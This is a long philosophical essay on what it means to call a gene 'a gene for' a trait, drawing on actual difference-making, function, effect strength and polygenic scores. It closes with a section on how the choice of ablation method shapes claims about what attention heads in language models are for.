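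- X causes Y.
- Y actually varies among the members of the population.
- The causal relationship holds over at least part of the range of values that other factors actually take there.
- The actual variation in X accounts for at least some of the actual variation in Y.

X passes the test for the last condition if, for at least one individual, Y would change if X took the value it already has in another individual.

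In a stock of flies that differ only at the purple locus and are all raised on the same food at the same temperature, giving a purple-eyed fly the alleles of a red-eyed one would turn its eyes red. The purple locus is therefore an actual difference-maker. The other 24 loci that Morgan's group knew to affect eye colour are only potential difference-makers, because every fly has the same alleles there. Temperature is also only a potential difference-maker, because it is the same for every fly.

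Waters held that this is a fact about the flies. Our interests lead us to ask about eye colour rather than wing shape, but they do not determine which cause of eye colour varies among the flies in the bottle. That seems right, and it gives geneticists a good reason to name the purple allele and not the other loci.

Waters's concept gives no general advantage to genes, though. Among cloned animals raised at different temperatures, temperature can be an actual difference-maker and genes cannot. It is also narrower than Dawkins's concept. An allele that every fly has can be "for" red eyes by Dawkins's definition, but it is not an actual difference-maker for anything.

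### Two bottles of flies

Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, argues that interests come back in through the choice of population. He reconstructs Waters's reasoning from four premises:

1. Once we have specified an actual difference in a population, the facts settle which causes are actual difference-makers.
2. Specifying an actual difference in a population is merely specifying an effect.
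3. Our interests influence which effect we specify, but that does not make its causes depend on our interests.
4. The line between actual difference-makers and other causes often matches the line people draw between "the" cause and the background conditions.

Waters concludes from the first three premises that the facts alone settle whether a cause is an actual difference-maker. With the fourth, it follows that Mill was often wrong. Northcott accepts every premise except the second. He thinks choosing a population specifies the effect and also restricts which values of the causes we may consider.

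Suppose there are two populations of flies in which a fly has red eyes if it has both a wild-type allele at the purple locus and a supply of a certain protein, and purple eyes if it lacks either one.

| | Alleles at the purple locus | Protein | Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle 1 | 50 flies with wild type, 50 with only purple | All 100 flies have it | 50 red, 50 purple |
| Bottle 2 | 100 flies with wild type | 50 flies have it, 50 lack it | 50 red, 50 purple |

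For both bottles, we can ask why half the flies have purple eyes rather than red, and the same rule connects allele, protein and eye colour. But the actual difference-maker is the allele in bottle 1 and the protein in bottle 2. If we pour the bottles together, the allele and the protein are both actual difference-makers.

In the general form of a difference-making claim, *c* here is having the protein and the alternative *c\** is lacking it. Every fly in bottle 1 has the protein, so choosing that bottle rules out *c\** before anyone looks for causes. Removing the protein would still turn red eyes purple in that bottle. Northcott concludes that the gene's privileged status in bottle 1 depends partly on our choice of that bottle.

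Waters could answer that the effects differ, because one is a difference among the flies in bottle 1 and the other is a difference among the flies in bottle 2. Choosing a bottle would then only be choosing an effect. But describing an effect as "the difference among these flies" already limits the causes to those that vary among them, which is Northcott's point. The two philosophers agree about which factor varies in each bottle and about what would happen to any fly if someone changed its allele or its protein supply.

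Northcott seems to have the stronger argument about Mill, but it does little to undermine the phrase "a gene for purple eyes". In both bottles, if a fly had the protein, having only purple alleles would make its eyes purple rather than red. But the allele explains the actual differences between flies only in bottle 1. A geneticist who means the explanatory claim has to name the population, and after that the answer doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

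Experimenters often build a population, rather than pick an existing one, so that the factor they want to study varies and others do not. Bridges did this with his testcross, in which only the hybrid parent's contribution varied.

The same problem arises with PKU. In a population where everyone eats ordinary food, the alleles are an actual difference-maker for intelligence. Among treated patients, who all have two damaged alleles, how well they keep to the diet can be one. It can be true both that diet explains the differences among patients and that the gene explains the difference between patients and everyone else.

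### Causes that stay the same

Ward raises a different problem for the view that only actual difference-makers explain. In 2015, people who saw the same photograph of a dress online disagreed about whether it was blue and black or white and gold. The photograph's colours vary mostly between blue and yellow, as daylight does. When researchers shifted them towards pink and green, the disagreement nearly vanished. The original photograph's colours were the same for every viewer, so they were not an actual difference-maker, but they help to explain the disagreement.

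Ward therefore proposes that a factor is a cause of variation if changing it would reduce the variance of the trait while the distribution of other factors, except those through which it acts on the trait, stays the same. All the flies in Bridges's testcross shared the purple partner allele, which is a cause of variation by this standard because a wild-type partner would have made all their eyes red. If red is scored as 0 and purple as 1, the variance would have fallen from about 0.25 to zero.

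So a full explanation of why these flies differ includes something they share. The phrase "a gene for purple eyes" names the allele that varied, but not the shared factor that allowed it to have an effect.

Stegmann gives an example from molecular biology in which scientists singled out a cause even though the product did not vary. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added RNA made of a single repeated base to an extract that could make proteins. They obtained chains of a single amino acid, phenylalanine, and concluded that the RNA had served as the template. The chains were all alike, so the RNA was not an actual difference-maker for their sequence.

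The RNA could be said to have made an actual difference across the wider set of trials, because other RNAs the experimenters tested produced no such chain. But they also varied the amino acid while keeping the RNA the same, and only phenylalanine gave a chain. By Waters's definition the amino acid was the difference-maker in those trials, yet nobody concluded that it was the template. Stegmann infers that "determining" a sequence must mean something other than actual difference-making. Dawkins's broader reading has less trouble here because it requires only a possible alternative, but it does not explain what makes something a template either.

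### Many states, many effects

Waters had a further argument for cases in which several factors vary. A cause has fine-grained specificity if it can take many values and each produces its own value of the effect, or nearly so. DNA has this relation to RNA. A stretch of ten bases can have 1,048,576 (4¹⁰) sequences, and each gives a different RNA sequence when a cell copies it. The copying enzyme is more like a switch, since without it the cell makes no RNA.

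This is a real difference between causes, and it does not depend on anyone's interest in DNA. But it becomes smaller at steps further from the DNA. The 64 possible triplets of bases each specify one of only 20 amino acids or a stop signal, so many changes in DNA leave the protein unchanged. Cells also control which products they make by combining many regulatory factors, usually without altering their DNA. A person's liver cells and nerve cells have practically the same DNA sequence, so the sequence cannot account for the differences between them.

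*Causal selection in context* (Farrell 2025) gives examples in which specificity does not distinguish genes from other causes. Ecologists exposed wood frog tadpoles to gradually increasing danger by varying either the number of predators or the amount of prey the predators ate. The tadpoles' body measurements changed in correspondingly small steps, so predator density is a specific cause of body size even though it is not a gene.

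Farrell's opposite example is Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder. The mutation and the disease are each either present or absent, so the gene is not a specific cause, although everyone calls the disease genetic. But how specific the gene is depends on the outcome chosen. The mutation is a repeated stretch of DNA, and people with more repeats tend to fall ill earlier, so the gene is a more specific cause of when the disease begins than of whether it occurs.

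PKU is a better example. The severity of its symptoms varies finely with how much phenylalanine a patient eats and, according to Farrell, much less closely with the particular mutation. Biologists still class PKU as a genetic disease. If they chose causes by specificity, they would explain the severity by diet.

Calling something "a gene for" a trait also doesn't require specificity. Two alleles are enough for the claim, so apricot would still be an allele for pale eyes relative to wild type if those were the only two alleles at the white locus.

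Waters suggested that specificity helps to explain why so much research centres on DNA. Farrell thinks it is largely the focus on DNA that explains why specificity looks like a mark of a good cause. Philosophers looked for such marks by surveying successful explanations in biology, and a great many of these came from genetics, which had the tools, money and trained people to produce them. Many of those tools rely on the way DNA and RNA strands match. Specific genetic causes would be common in such a sample even if other kinds of cause were just as worth knowing about, so their frequency does not justify favouring genes.

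In an earlier version of the paper, Farrell adds that geneticists were interested in whole traits long before they could alter a DNA sequence. In 1927, Muller speculated that artificial mutation might give people control over human traits. Nobody yet knew of the specific relation between DNA and RNA, so it cannot have drawn him to the subject.

Farrell does not measure how biased the sample is, and the argument is compatible with specificity being valuable where it exists. Someone who wants to change an RNA sequence precisely has good reason to start with the DNA. Farrell also does not accuse geneticists of choosing arbitrarily, since it is sensible to study the causes one has the tools to change. But this practice means that the number of known "genes for" traits, compared with the number of known diets or temperatures that affect them, partly reflects which causes biologists have been able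 to vary.

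## Should "gene for" be kept for stronger claims?

On the difference-making reading, an allele can be "for" a trait even if its effect is slight and the path from allele to trait is long. Some critics would reserve the phrase for alleles that meet a higher standard. The philosopher Kaplan and the biologist Pigliucci want evidence that natural selection has maintained the allele because of the trait. In *A Gene for* (2005), the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler wants the gene's effect to be strong and direct.

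### For as function

Kaplan and Pigliucci think that "for" in "a gene for" refers to function, as it does when we ask what a corkscrew is for. They give the example of an ocean current that erodes a beach. We may know exactly how the current does this, but we would not say that the current is for eroding the beach. Similarly, knowing that a gene affects a trait, and how, would not show that the gene is for the trait.

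They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" account, on which the functions of a trait are those of its effects that explain why natural selection has recently maintained it. An allele is then for a trait in a population only if its association with the trait explains why the allele has persisted there in the recent past. Ideally, a biologist who makes this claim would know four things:

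- People or organisms with the allele have the trait more often than others do.
- The main biochemical and developmental steps lead from the allele to the trait.
- Selection really did act on this trait in the species' recent history. A plausible story about the trait's usefulness is not enough, and the evidence has to include comparisons with related species.
- Selection on the trait could account for how common the allele is.

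Kaplan and Pigliucci doubt that anyone will ever have all of this. It is especially hard to get for humans, since researchers cannot knock out people's genes or breed people for experiments.

Kaplan and Pigliucci's best human example is an allele called FY-0. About 87% of people in sub-Saharan Africa have it, and it is almost absent from populations with no history of malaria. People with FY-0 lack a substance called FY, without which the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* has difficulty multiplying. Kaplan and Pigliucci tentatively call FY-0 a gene for partial malaria resistance, because the evidence barely meets their requirements. This geographic pattern suggests that malaria kept the allele common, but it isn't enough to show this by itself, because neighbouring populations share ancestors as well as diseases.

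On this account, a gene can stop being for something without any change in what it does. People with one copy of a cystic fibrosis allele may be highly resistant to typhoid fever, while people with two have cystic fibrosis. Typhoid has not been a major threat to most Western populations in recent generations, so Kaplan and Pigliucci suggest that these alleles were once for typhoid resistance and are now for nothing. The same could happen if a resistance allele became so common that the parasite died out in the region. Resistance would then no longer help to maintain the allele, and after enough generations the allele would no longer be for resistance, although its carriers would be as hard to infect as ever.

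### Where the two readings disagree

Many alleles make a difference to a trait without having that effect as their function. Kaplan and Pigliucci reject Dawkins's gene for dyslexia because selection surely never favoured an allele for causing dyslexia. They reject genes for reading too, since reading ability was probably never under direct selection. The allele CCR5-Delta32 protects people against HIV, but some researchers have conjectured that it became common about 600 years ago because it protected against bubonic plague. If so, it is not yet a gene for HIV resistance, though it could become one if selection came to maintain it because it protects against HIV.

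The *hsp90* gene of fruit flies is a more extreme case. Its protein helps to protect a developing fly from heat. When a mutation or a chemical impairs the protein, abnormalities can appear in almost any part of the adult body, and which ones appear depends on the fly's other genes. So a damaged *hsp90* allele can make a difference to almost any trait, given the right genetic background. Kaplan and Pigliucci accept that the gene is for buffering development against heat shock, but not that it is for any of these abnormalities.

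An allele can also have a function without making the corresponding difference. Suppose malaria maintained FY-0 in a population until recently, and a member of that population moves to a country without malaria. By Kaplan and Pigliucci's standard, the allele is still for resistance, but replacing it would not change whether this person catches malaria there.

An allele can be "for" a trait on either reading but not the other. This is because a claim about function explains why the allele is common, while a difference-making claim describes what would happen if another allele replaced it. Evidence for one claim is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other.

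### Did "for" ever mean purpose?

The obvious reply to Kaplan and Pigliucci is that geneticists have not used "a gene for" a trait to talk about purpose. Morgan's group named the gene purple after a mutation they maintained in bottles of fruit flies, and nobody supposed that nature had selected the mutation for making eyes purple. Adopting the functional reading would force geneticists to give up the phrase for nearly all the mutants in classical genetics and disease alleles in medicine. Orgogozo and colleagues ask whether a gene whose mutation is lethal should be called a "life gene", and treat such labels as shorthand for a difference.

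Kaplan and Pigliucci respond that geneticists who talk to journalists cannot control how other people understand their words. They cite newspaper reports from 1997 and 1998 of genes for intelligence, for a high sex drive and for being an "evening person". They are probably right that such reports mislead, but the functional reading does not correct the most likely mistake. Someone who reads about "a gene for intelligence" is more likely to conclude that the gene makes people intelligent than that natural selection recently maintained it. An allele could meet all four of Kaplan and Pigliucci's requirements and still have a small effect that depends on diet or schooling. Their standard might help indirectly, because the research it requires would uncover such complications.

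Kaplan and Pigliucci also sometimes use the phrase themselves in the way they reject. They imagine ten genes that each delay a plant's flowering by a fixed number of days, and say each would "legitimately be considered a gene for delaying flowering". They mention only a difference in flowering time here, not selection.

Even a well-studied gene may not have one clear function. One example is *phyB*, a gene in the plant *Arabidopsis* for a protein that responds to the ratio of red to far-red light. Leaves absorb red light and reflect far-red, so the ratio falls when other plants are close. The plant then puts its resources into growing upwards, branches less and flowers sooner. Mutations in *phyB* affect germination, leaf production, branching and flowering time, but some of these effects may be by-products. For example, the mutants may produce leaves differently only because they grow more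 slowly.

It is also unclear which effect in the chain is the function. One could say that *phyB* is for detecting light, for triggering a growth hormone or for coping with crowded conditions. Kaplan and Pigliucci conclude that it is for detecting light and, indirectly, for a set of flexible responses, but leave open which of these responses are adaptive. By contrast, a botanist can test whether *phyB* makes a difference to leaf production without first working out its evolutionary history.

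Biologists can ask worthwhile questions about function without using the phrase "gene for". For example, they can say that malaria resistance is a function of FY-0, drawing a distinction like Haig's between an allele's functions and its side-effects.

### Kendler's five requirements

Kendler is concerned with the mistake newspaper readers are more likely to make. He traces "a gene for" to preformationism, an old theory that the egg or sperm already contains the parts of the adult in miniature. The English geneticist William Bateson still wrote in this spirit in 1902: "We can pull out the yellowness and plug in greenness". Kendler argues that "a gene for" is appropriate only if the gene has a strong and specific association with the trait in all known environments, the path from gene to trait is short or well understood, and the trait is the right level at which to explain what the gene does.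 He asks whether any gene linked to a psychiatric disorder meets these requirements.

Kendler's model of a strong association is the Mendelian disorder, which a single gene causes as predictably as genes determined the traits of Mendel's peas. Anyone with the mutation for Huntington's disease who lives long enough develops the disease, and nobody develops it without the mutation. Kendler compares this with weaker associations using the odds ratio, which is the odds of an illness among people with a risk factor divided by the odds among people without it. The odds are the number of people who get the illness divided by the number who do not.

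For a perfectly Mendelian disorder, the odds ratio is infinite, but Kendler sets the threshold at about 100. The last column of this table shows what each ratio would mean for an illness that affects 1% of people without the risk factor.

| Risk factor and illness | Odds ratio | Risk with the factor, if it is 1% without |
|---|---|---|
| Kendler's figure for a Mendelian gene | 100 | 50% |
| Heavy smoking and small cell lung cancer | 20 | 17% |
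| Work with asbestos and mesothelioma | 15 | 13% |
| Severe stressful events and major depression | 12 | 11% |
| The APOE-4 allele and Alzheimer's disease, in people of European descent | 3 | 2.9% |
| A typical gene in psychiatric studies up to 2005 | 1.3 | 1.3% |

The figure in the last row is the median of ten estimates, which ranged from 1.07 to 1.57. The estimates came from meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Kendler left out meta-analyses that had failed to support the original finding, so even these modest figures probably overstate the effects of the genes that psychiatrists had proposed.

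An association is specific if the gene affects only one disorder and the disorder depends on only one gene. Psychiatric genes seem to meet neither condition. In a large study of twins, one set of genetic influences raised the risk of drug abuse, alcohol dependence, conduct disorder and antisocial personality disorder. Another raised the risk of depression, generalised anxiety and phobias, and the environment distinguished those three from one another. A meta-analysis of 20 genome scans found ten regions that probably contain genes that affect the risk of schizophrenia. Kendler remarks that nobody calls a romantic breakup "an environment for depression", although stressful events have a much stronger association with depression than any gene he reviewed.

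The requirement that the effect hold in all known environments excludes the alleles behind PKU as well as psychiatric genes, because a low-phenylalanine diet can prevent much of their effect. Yet PKU is a standard example of a Mendelian disorder. For genes whose effects depend on circumstances, Kendler suggests writing "X is a gene for Y given exposure to environment Z". This wording still claims that the gene makes a difference to the trait, but it specifies part of the setting in which it does so.

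Kendler illustrates causal closeness with a jumbo jet, which has about as many parts as a person has genes. If someone removes two feet of hydraulic cable between the cockpit and the wing flaps, the plane cannot take off, but most people would hesitate to call the missing piece "a cable for flying" because too many steps separate it from the flight. Kendler expects the path from a gene to schizophrenia to be far longer. He thinks "gene for" is more plausible when a mutation disables an enzyme and a toxic substance builds up as a result. However, closeness depends on how finely one divides the path, and a biochemist could find dozens of steps even in the enzyme case.

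His last requirement concerns the level at which we describe the effect. Suppose an allele gives people perfect pitch, and people with perfect pitch particularly enjoy Mozart. The allele makes a difference to liking Mozart, but it probably affects the enjoyment of Haydn and Brahms too, so "a gene for perfect pitch" is more informative than "a gene for liking Mozart". Kendler expects psychiatric genes also to act on something more basic than a disorder, such as how nerve cells migrate in the developing brain or how a person responds to threats.

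### Weak causes are still causes

Kendler concluded that psychiatric genes meet none of his requirements, with more confidence about some than about others. Many of these genes could still make a difference. Suppose an illness affects 100 in every 10,000 people with one allele and about 130 in every 10,000 otherwise similar people with another (an odds ratio of 1.3). If replacing the first allele with the second would raise the risk by this amount, the second allele is a cause of the illness. It is still a poor guide to who will fall ill, because almost 99% of the people who have it will not.

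James Woodward, whose theory of causation Waters appealed to, treats several of Kendler's requirements as ways in which causes differ from one another. In *Causation in Biology*, Woodward (2009) calls a causal relationship stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change. It is proportional if changes in the cause correspond to changes in the effect and the description of each leaves out irrelevant detail. Causes also differ in specificity. A relationship can be causal even if it is unstable, as with the PKU alleles, or described at an unhelpful level, as with Mozart.

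Kendler's requirements therefore seem more useful as a list of what to report than as conditions for using the phrase. A geneticist can say that an allele makes a difference to depression and then report how large the difference is, which environments it holds in and which other disorders the allele affects. Any cut-off for "strong enough" would be arbitrary, and if a gene fell just short of it, readers would learn less from being told only that it is not "a gene for" the disorder than from seeing the odds ratio.

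The strength of an association also depends partly on the population. Radick (2020), in *Making sense of Mendelian genes*, points out that Mendel chose pea varieties with clear-cut differences, such as yellow or green seeds with nothing in between, and with traits that did not change with the conditions. Wild fruit flies do not show such tidy patterns of inheritance, and Morgan's group had to breed out the variation that obscured them. Kendler therefore judged psychiatric genes against a standard that came partly from carefully prepared stocks, and no one has prepared human populations in this way.

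### Traits with thousands of contributing variants

The debate over whether heredity works through a few large differences or many small ones is older than the word "gene". *Beyond Mendel* recounts that Francis Galton studied continuously varying traits such as human height, while the biologists who rediscovered Mendel's work emphasised discrete differences and largely displaced Galton's approach. Fisher later showed that the two views were compatible. If a trait depends on very many genes, each adding a very small effect, Mendel's rules produce the smooth distributions that Galton's followers had measured.

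Most complex human traits turned out to be of this kind, as Woodward and Kendler explain in *Polygene Risk Scores* (2023). In the 1980s and 1990s, geneticists expected to find a few genes with large effects on each trait, but they mostly failed. They turned to genome-wide association studies, which test a huge number of sites where a single letter of DNA varies. A 2009 study of schizophrenia found only one variant with a statistically significant association. The researchers then combined many variants into a polygenic score, which adds up a person's variants and weights each by the strength of its association with the illness.

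In a separate sample, chance alone would produce a difference in scores like the one between people with and without schizophrenia about twice in 10²⁸ trials. But the score accounted for only 3% of the variance in liability to the illness. A large enough study can make us almost certain of a very small effect, so a tiny *p*-value is no evidence that a gene meets Kendler's requirement of strength.

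Scores have improved as studies have grown. By 2020, a study of nearly 80,000 people with schizophrenia and 250,000 without it had produced a score that accounted for just over 7% of the variance. A 2022 score for years of education, based on more than three million people, accounted for 13%. Each score combines many variants, so any single variant accounts for only a tiny share. This supports Kendler's expectation in 2005 that genes found later would have smaller effects than those already known.

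Most variants in these scores also fail the difference-making test, but for another reason. Woodward and Kendler argue that a variant counts as a cause only if changing it would change the average outcome in the population. Most of these variants are associated with a trait only because they lie near a variant that affects it, just as the vestigial allele predicts purple eyes in Bridges's flies. In two large studies of depression and schizophrenia from 2020, researchers could identify fewer than 10% of the associated variants as likely causes. We therefore have to ask whether a variant affects schizophrenia at all before we ask whether its effect is large enough to make it "a gene for" schizophrenia.

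### Genes as treatments

One way to find out is to compare siblings. A parent who has two different alleles at a locus passes one of them to each child at random. Madole and Harden (2023), in *Building causal knowledge in behavior genetics*, compare this to a medical trial in which researchers randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo. If siblings who inherited one allele differ on average from those who inherited the other, the difference is an average treatment effect, and the allele or something close to it on the chromosome is the cause.

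*Identifying Causal Genotype–Phenotype Relationships for Population‐Sampled Parent–Child Trios* defines the average causal effect of an allele A on a trait Y as:

E[Y(A = 1)] − E[Y(A = 0)]

E stands for the average. The first term is the average trait if the parent passes on A, and the second is the average if the parent passes on the alternative. The definition has the same form as Fisher's average effect of a gene substitution, but it explicitly compares two possible outcomes for the same child.

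Madole and Harden use a preschool experiment to show what an average effect leaves out. In the early 1960s, researchers in Ypsilanti, Michigan, randomly assigned disadvantaged children to a two-year preschool programme or to no preschool. By age 40, those who had attended had less than half as many arrests as the others. Yet three of the six people with the most criminal charges had attended. Preschool reduced crime on average, but its effect varied from person to person and depended on other causes, and the experiment did not show how it worked. Madole and Harden call such causes "shallow" and hold that most genetic causes of behaviour are of this kind.

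By this standard a gene can affect behaviour without meeting any of Kendler's requirements. Madole and Harden add, in *Causal complexity in human research* (2023), that social scientists already accept weak causes outside genetics. For example, when families received housing vouchers at random to leave poor neighbourhoods, their children's college attendance rose by 2.5 percentage points. The effect was small, but few readers would deny that the move was a cause.

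A family comparison still does not isolate a single allele, because children inherit long stretches of chromosome. Madole and Harden compare a measured variant to the birth dates in a study of the Dutch famine of 1944–45. Researchers used men's reported dates and places of birth to work out who had been exposed to the famine before birth. A recorded date indicated an exposure that might have affected a man's health, but recording it had no effect on his health. Similarly, a variant may only indicate that a child inherited a stretch of DNA that contains the real cause.

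The average effect may also differ between groups. *Causal interpretations of family GWAS in the presence of heterogeneous effects* examines what happens when an allele affects some people more than others. A parent with two copies of the same allele always passes on that allele, so only the children of a parent with two different alleles provide a random comparison. If the allele has an unusually large effect in those families, the estimate will be too high for the population as a whole.

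Polygenic scores raise a further problem, because two people can have the same score but share few of the variants that contribute to it. Kate Lynch and colleagues, whom Madole and Harden quote, liken a score to "a drug with thousands of ingredients of small efficacy", with the ingredients varying at random from pill to pill. Such a drug can work on average, but researchers could not tell from a trial which ingredients matter or how. Madole and Harden reply that preschool programmes and psychotherapy are mixtures too, because no two people receive quite the same treatment. This is a good defence of calling the score's average effect causal, but it does not justify calling any one variant "a gene for" the outcome.

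The psychologist Eric Turkheimer objected that even the score for education accounts for less than 5% of the variance within families. Madole and Harden respond that 5% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, or to a difference of nearly half a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. That is not trivial, but it is again the combined effect of a great many variants.

*The meaning of "cause" in genetics* (Lynch, 2021) distinguishes two claims that the phrase "a gene for" can confuse. One is about the cause of a trait in an individual, which geneticists can assess only when a single gene reliably produces the trait and follows a predictable pattern of inheritance. The other is about the causes of differences within a population, which usually involve many genes. A doctor can tell a patient that the Huntington's mutation caused the disease. But if an allele raises the number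 of cases of a disease from 100 to 130 per 10,000 people, a doctor cannot tell whether a particular patient would have been healthy without it.

### Why people still think genes make traits

Many geneticists have explained that "a gene for" is shorthand for a difference, yet the belief that genes simply make traits has survived. Radick, a historian of science, thinks this is partly because the phrase came before the meaning it is said to abbreviate. An abbreviation normally comes after the longer expression, and people who know what "USB" refers to do not mistake it for something else. But Bateson and his colleagues were already treating genes as makers of traits in the first decade of the twentieth century. Critics of Mendelism, at first including Morgan, insisted that the same hereditary factor could have different effects in different conditions. When Morgan's group described "factor for"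 as shorthand in 1915, they were trying to change the phrase's existing meaning.

Their longer expression was also cumbersome. One of their examples compared a red primrose, which produces red flowers at about 20 °C and white flowers at 30 °C, with a white variety, which produces white flowers at both. Strictly speaking, they wrote, the constant difference between the varieties is which colours they can produce at which temperatures, not their colour. People understandably went on calling one red and the other white.

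Radick puts most of the blame on teaching. Genetics courses usually begin with Mendel's peas, where one gene seems to determine each trait, and students learn to treat new cases the same way until that fails. Later they learn about other genes, the environment and chance, but as exceptions to the rule. Radick argues that, as a result, even well-educated people may deny that genes determine traits when asked, but still reason as if genes did.

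Radick finds an example in Siddhartha Mukherjee's popular book *The Gene* (2016). Mukherjee explains that more than a hundred regions of the genome contribute to schizophrenia and that no single gene stands out. But in a long footnote added just before publication, he reports excitedly on a single gene strongly associated with schizophrenia. Radick reads the wording of this footnote as a return to the idea of one gene for one illness.

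The textbook rule is also too simple for eye colour, where students often learn that a person with two copies of "the blue-eye allele" has blue eyes. *Young Adults' Belief in Genetic Determinism* describes "the gene for blue eyes" as a label for any of several alleles that can reduce the pigment, so the phrase does not refer to one piece of DNA.

Radick and his colleagues Annie Jamieson and Jenny Lewis taught an introductory course at the University of Leeds in autumn 2013 to test whether the order of teaching matters. They based it on the ideas of W. F. R. Weldon, an Oxford biologist and critic of Mendelism who died in 1906 and left a book on inheritance unfinished. The course began with the variability of traits and how a gene's effect depends on other genes and the environment. It presented Mendel's peas as a special case in which breeders had minimized those influences.

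The 28 students were taking degrees outside science. They filled in a questionnaire on genetic determinism before and after the course, as did 28 biology students on a standard course that started with Mendel. On average, the biology students' belief in genetic determinism did not change. The students on the new course became less determinist, and the change was statistically significant.

Radick calls the result only suggestive, because the groups were small and both the students and the courses differed in many ways. Students were not randomly assigned to the courses, so the change might reflect the teachers, or a greater openness among students who were not training as biologists. A questionnaire is also an awkward test of Radick's own account, which holds that people reject determinism when asked but rely on it when they reason. The experiment changed a whole course, so it cannot show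 whether avoiding the words "gene for" would have any effect.

By 2020, Radick was working on a larger study with the psychologist Brian Donovan, the biologist Michelle Smith and more than fifty genetics teachers in the United States. They planned randomised trials and sessions in which students think aloud while working through problems. The sessions could show whether students who reject determinism on paper still rely on it in practice.

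## How does the choice of ablation decide what an attention head is "for"?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and a good model gives "Mary" a high probability. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the model until its predictions improve. Because no programmer wrote the rules behind these predictions, researchers have to examine the model's parts to learn how it works. Like geneticists, they often say that a part is "for" something, such as copying names or making a verb agree with its subject.

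Most language models are transformers. A transformer has a list of numbers for each position in the text, and its layers add to these lists in turn. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head takes a weighted mixture of information from that position and earlier ones and adds the result to the list. Each layer also has a block of artificial neurons, which works on one position at a time. Later components take as input the sum of everything earlier ones have added. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use because it is easy to study, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

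Researchers also look for features, which are directions or units in the model's internal activity that seem to stand for something, such as a plural noun. To find them, many train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite that activity as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands.

Knowing when a component is active isn't enough to tell what it is for. Researchers at first read a head's purpose from its attention weights, which show how much it draws on each word. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes experiments that undermined this practice. Very different weights could produce the same predictions, and removing the words with the highest weights often had little effect.

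*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a similar example for features. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method had ranked features for this kind of question. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, but switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. A feature can track a behaviour without making a difference to it, just as the vestigial allele predicts purple eyes without causing them.

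Researchers therefore use ablation. They replace a component's output with another value while the model runs, and measure how its behaviour changes.

### What goes in its place

The effect of ablating a component A in a model M is the change in performance:

Δ(M, A) = P(M without A) − P(M)

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use this definition with P as the average loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from those of the intact model. A larger Δ then means a more important component. The formula looks complete, but "M without A" is not yet a definite model. Later components will read some value where A's output used to be, and the researcher has to choose that value. There are five common choices:

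- Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over some set of prompts (the texts that researchers give the model).
- Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another prompt, picked at random.
- Counterfactual ablation replaces it with the component's output on a prompt that differs from the original only in the detail under study.
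- Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, replaces it with whichever constant value does the least damage on average.

In the general form of a difference-making claim, *c* is the component's normal output and *c\** is the replacement value. The setting *S* includes the rest of the model and the prompts. A claim that a head is "for" a behaviour is therefore incomplete until the researcher states the replacement value.

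### A head that writes 10 + *s*

An imaginary model shows how much can depend on this choice. It receives two kinds of prompt equally often, and one of its heads writes the number 10 + *s*, where *s* is +1 for one kind and −1 for the other. A later step subtracts 10, which leaves the correct result, *s*.

| Replacement value | What the later step receives | Final result | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
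| Zero | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| The head's mean | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Its output on the other kind of prompt | 10 − *s* | −*s* | 2 |
| Its output on another prompt of the same kind | 10 + *s* | *s* | 0 |

Under zero ablation, the error is 11 for one kind of prompt and 9 for the other, so the mean is 10. All four results are correct and describe the same head. A reader who saw only the first row might think the model could do almost nothing without the head, while one who saw only the last might think the head did nothing.

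The difference between 10 and 1 comes from the constant that the later step subtracts. Suppose a second model's head writes only *s*, with no later subtraction. The two models give the same answer to every prompt, but zero ablation of the head causes a mean error of 10 in the first model and 1 in the second. Mean ablation causes a mean error of 1 in both. If the aim is to find which component distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, zero ablation is misleading here, because most of its effect comes from where the model stores a constant.

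Resample ablation draws a prompt of the same kind half the time and one of the other kind half the time, so its mean error is also 1. This match with mean ablation depends on the error measure. The mean squared error is still 1 for mean ablation, but it is 2 for resample ablation and 101 for zero ablation.

The mix of prompts also matters, much as allele frequencies matter to Fisher's average effect. If 90% of the prompts are of the +1 kind, the head's mean output is 10.8 and the mean error under mean ablation falls from 1 to 0.36. If all of them are of that kind, the mean is 11, which is what the head writes anyway, so mean ablation has no effect even though the head works as before. A researcher who averages over prompts that all share a feature therefore cannot detect a head whose function is to indicate that feature.

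### Two names or three

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had to avoid this mistake when they studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. Wang and colleagues explained most of this performance with 26 heads that form a circuit, meaning a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Some heads detect that a name has already appeared. Others keep later heads from attending to the repeated name, and the "Name Mover Heads" copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

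To test the circuit, they used what they called knockouts, the word geneticists use for disabling a gene. They rejected zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. They also found its results noisy. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the prompts used for the average and removes whatever varies.

Wang and colleagues took their averages from sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", where no name is repeated and no single name is the right answer. They could not use sentences from the task itself, because every one of those repeats a name, so the average output of a head that detects repetition would still indicate a repeated name.

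They also averaged only over sentences with the same template. The same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another, so averaging over all templates would have blurred the grammatical information at that position. They wanted to keep this information and remove only what the model needs to choose between the names.

The claim that a head is for detecting a repeated name rests on a comparison with that head's usual output in a three-name sentence of the same form. If the head also helps with grammar, this ablation hides that contribution by design. That is reasonable when the question is about names, but the experiment cannot show that the head deals only with names.

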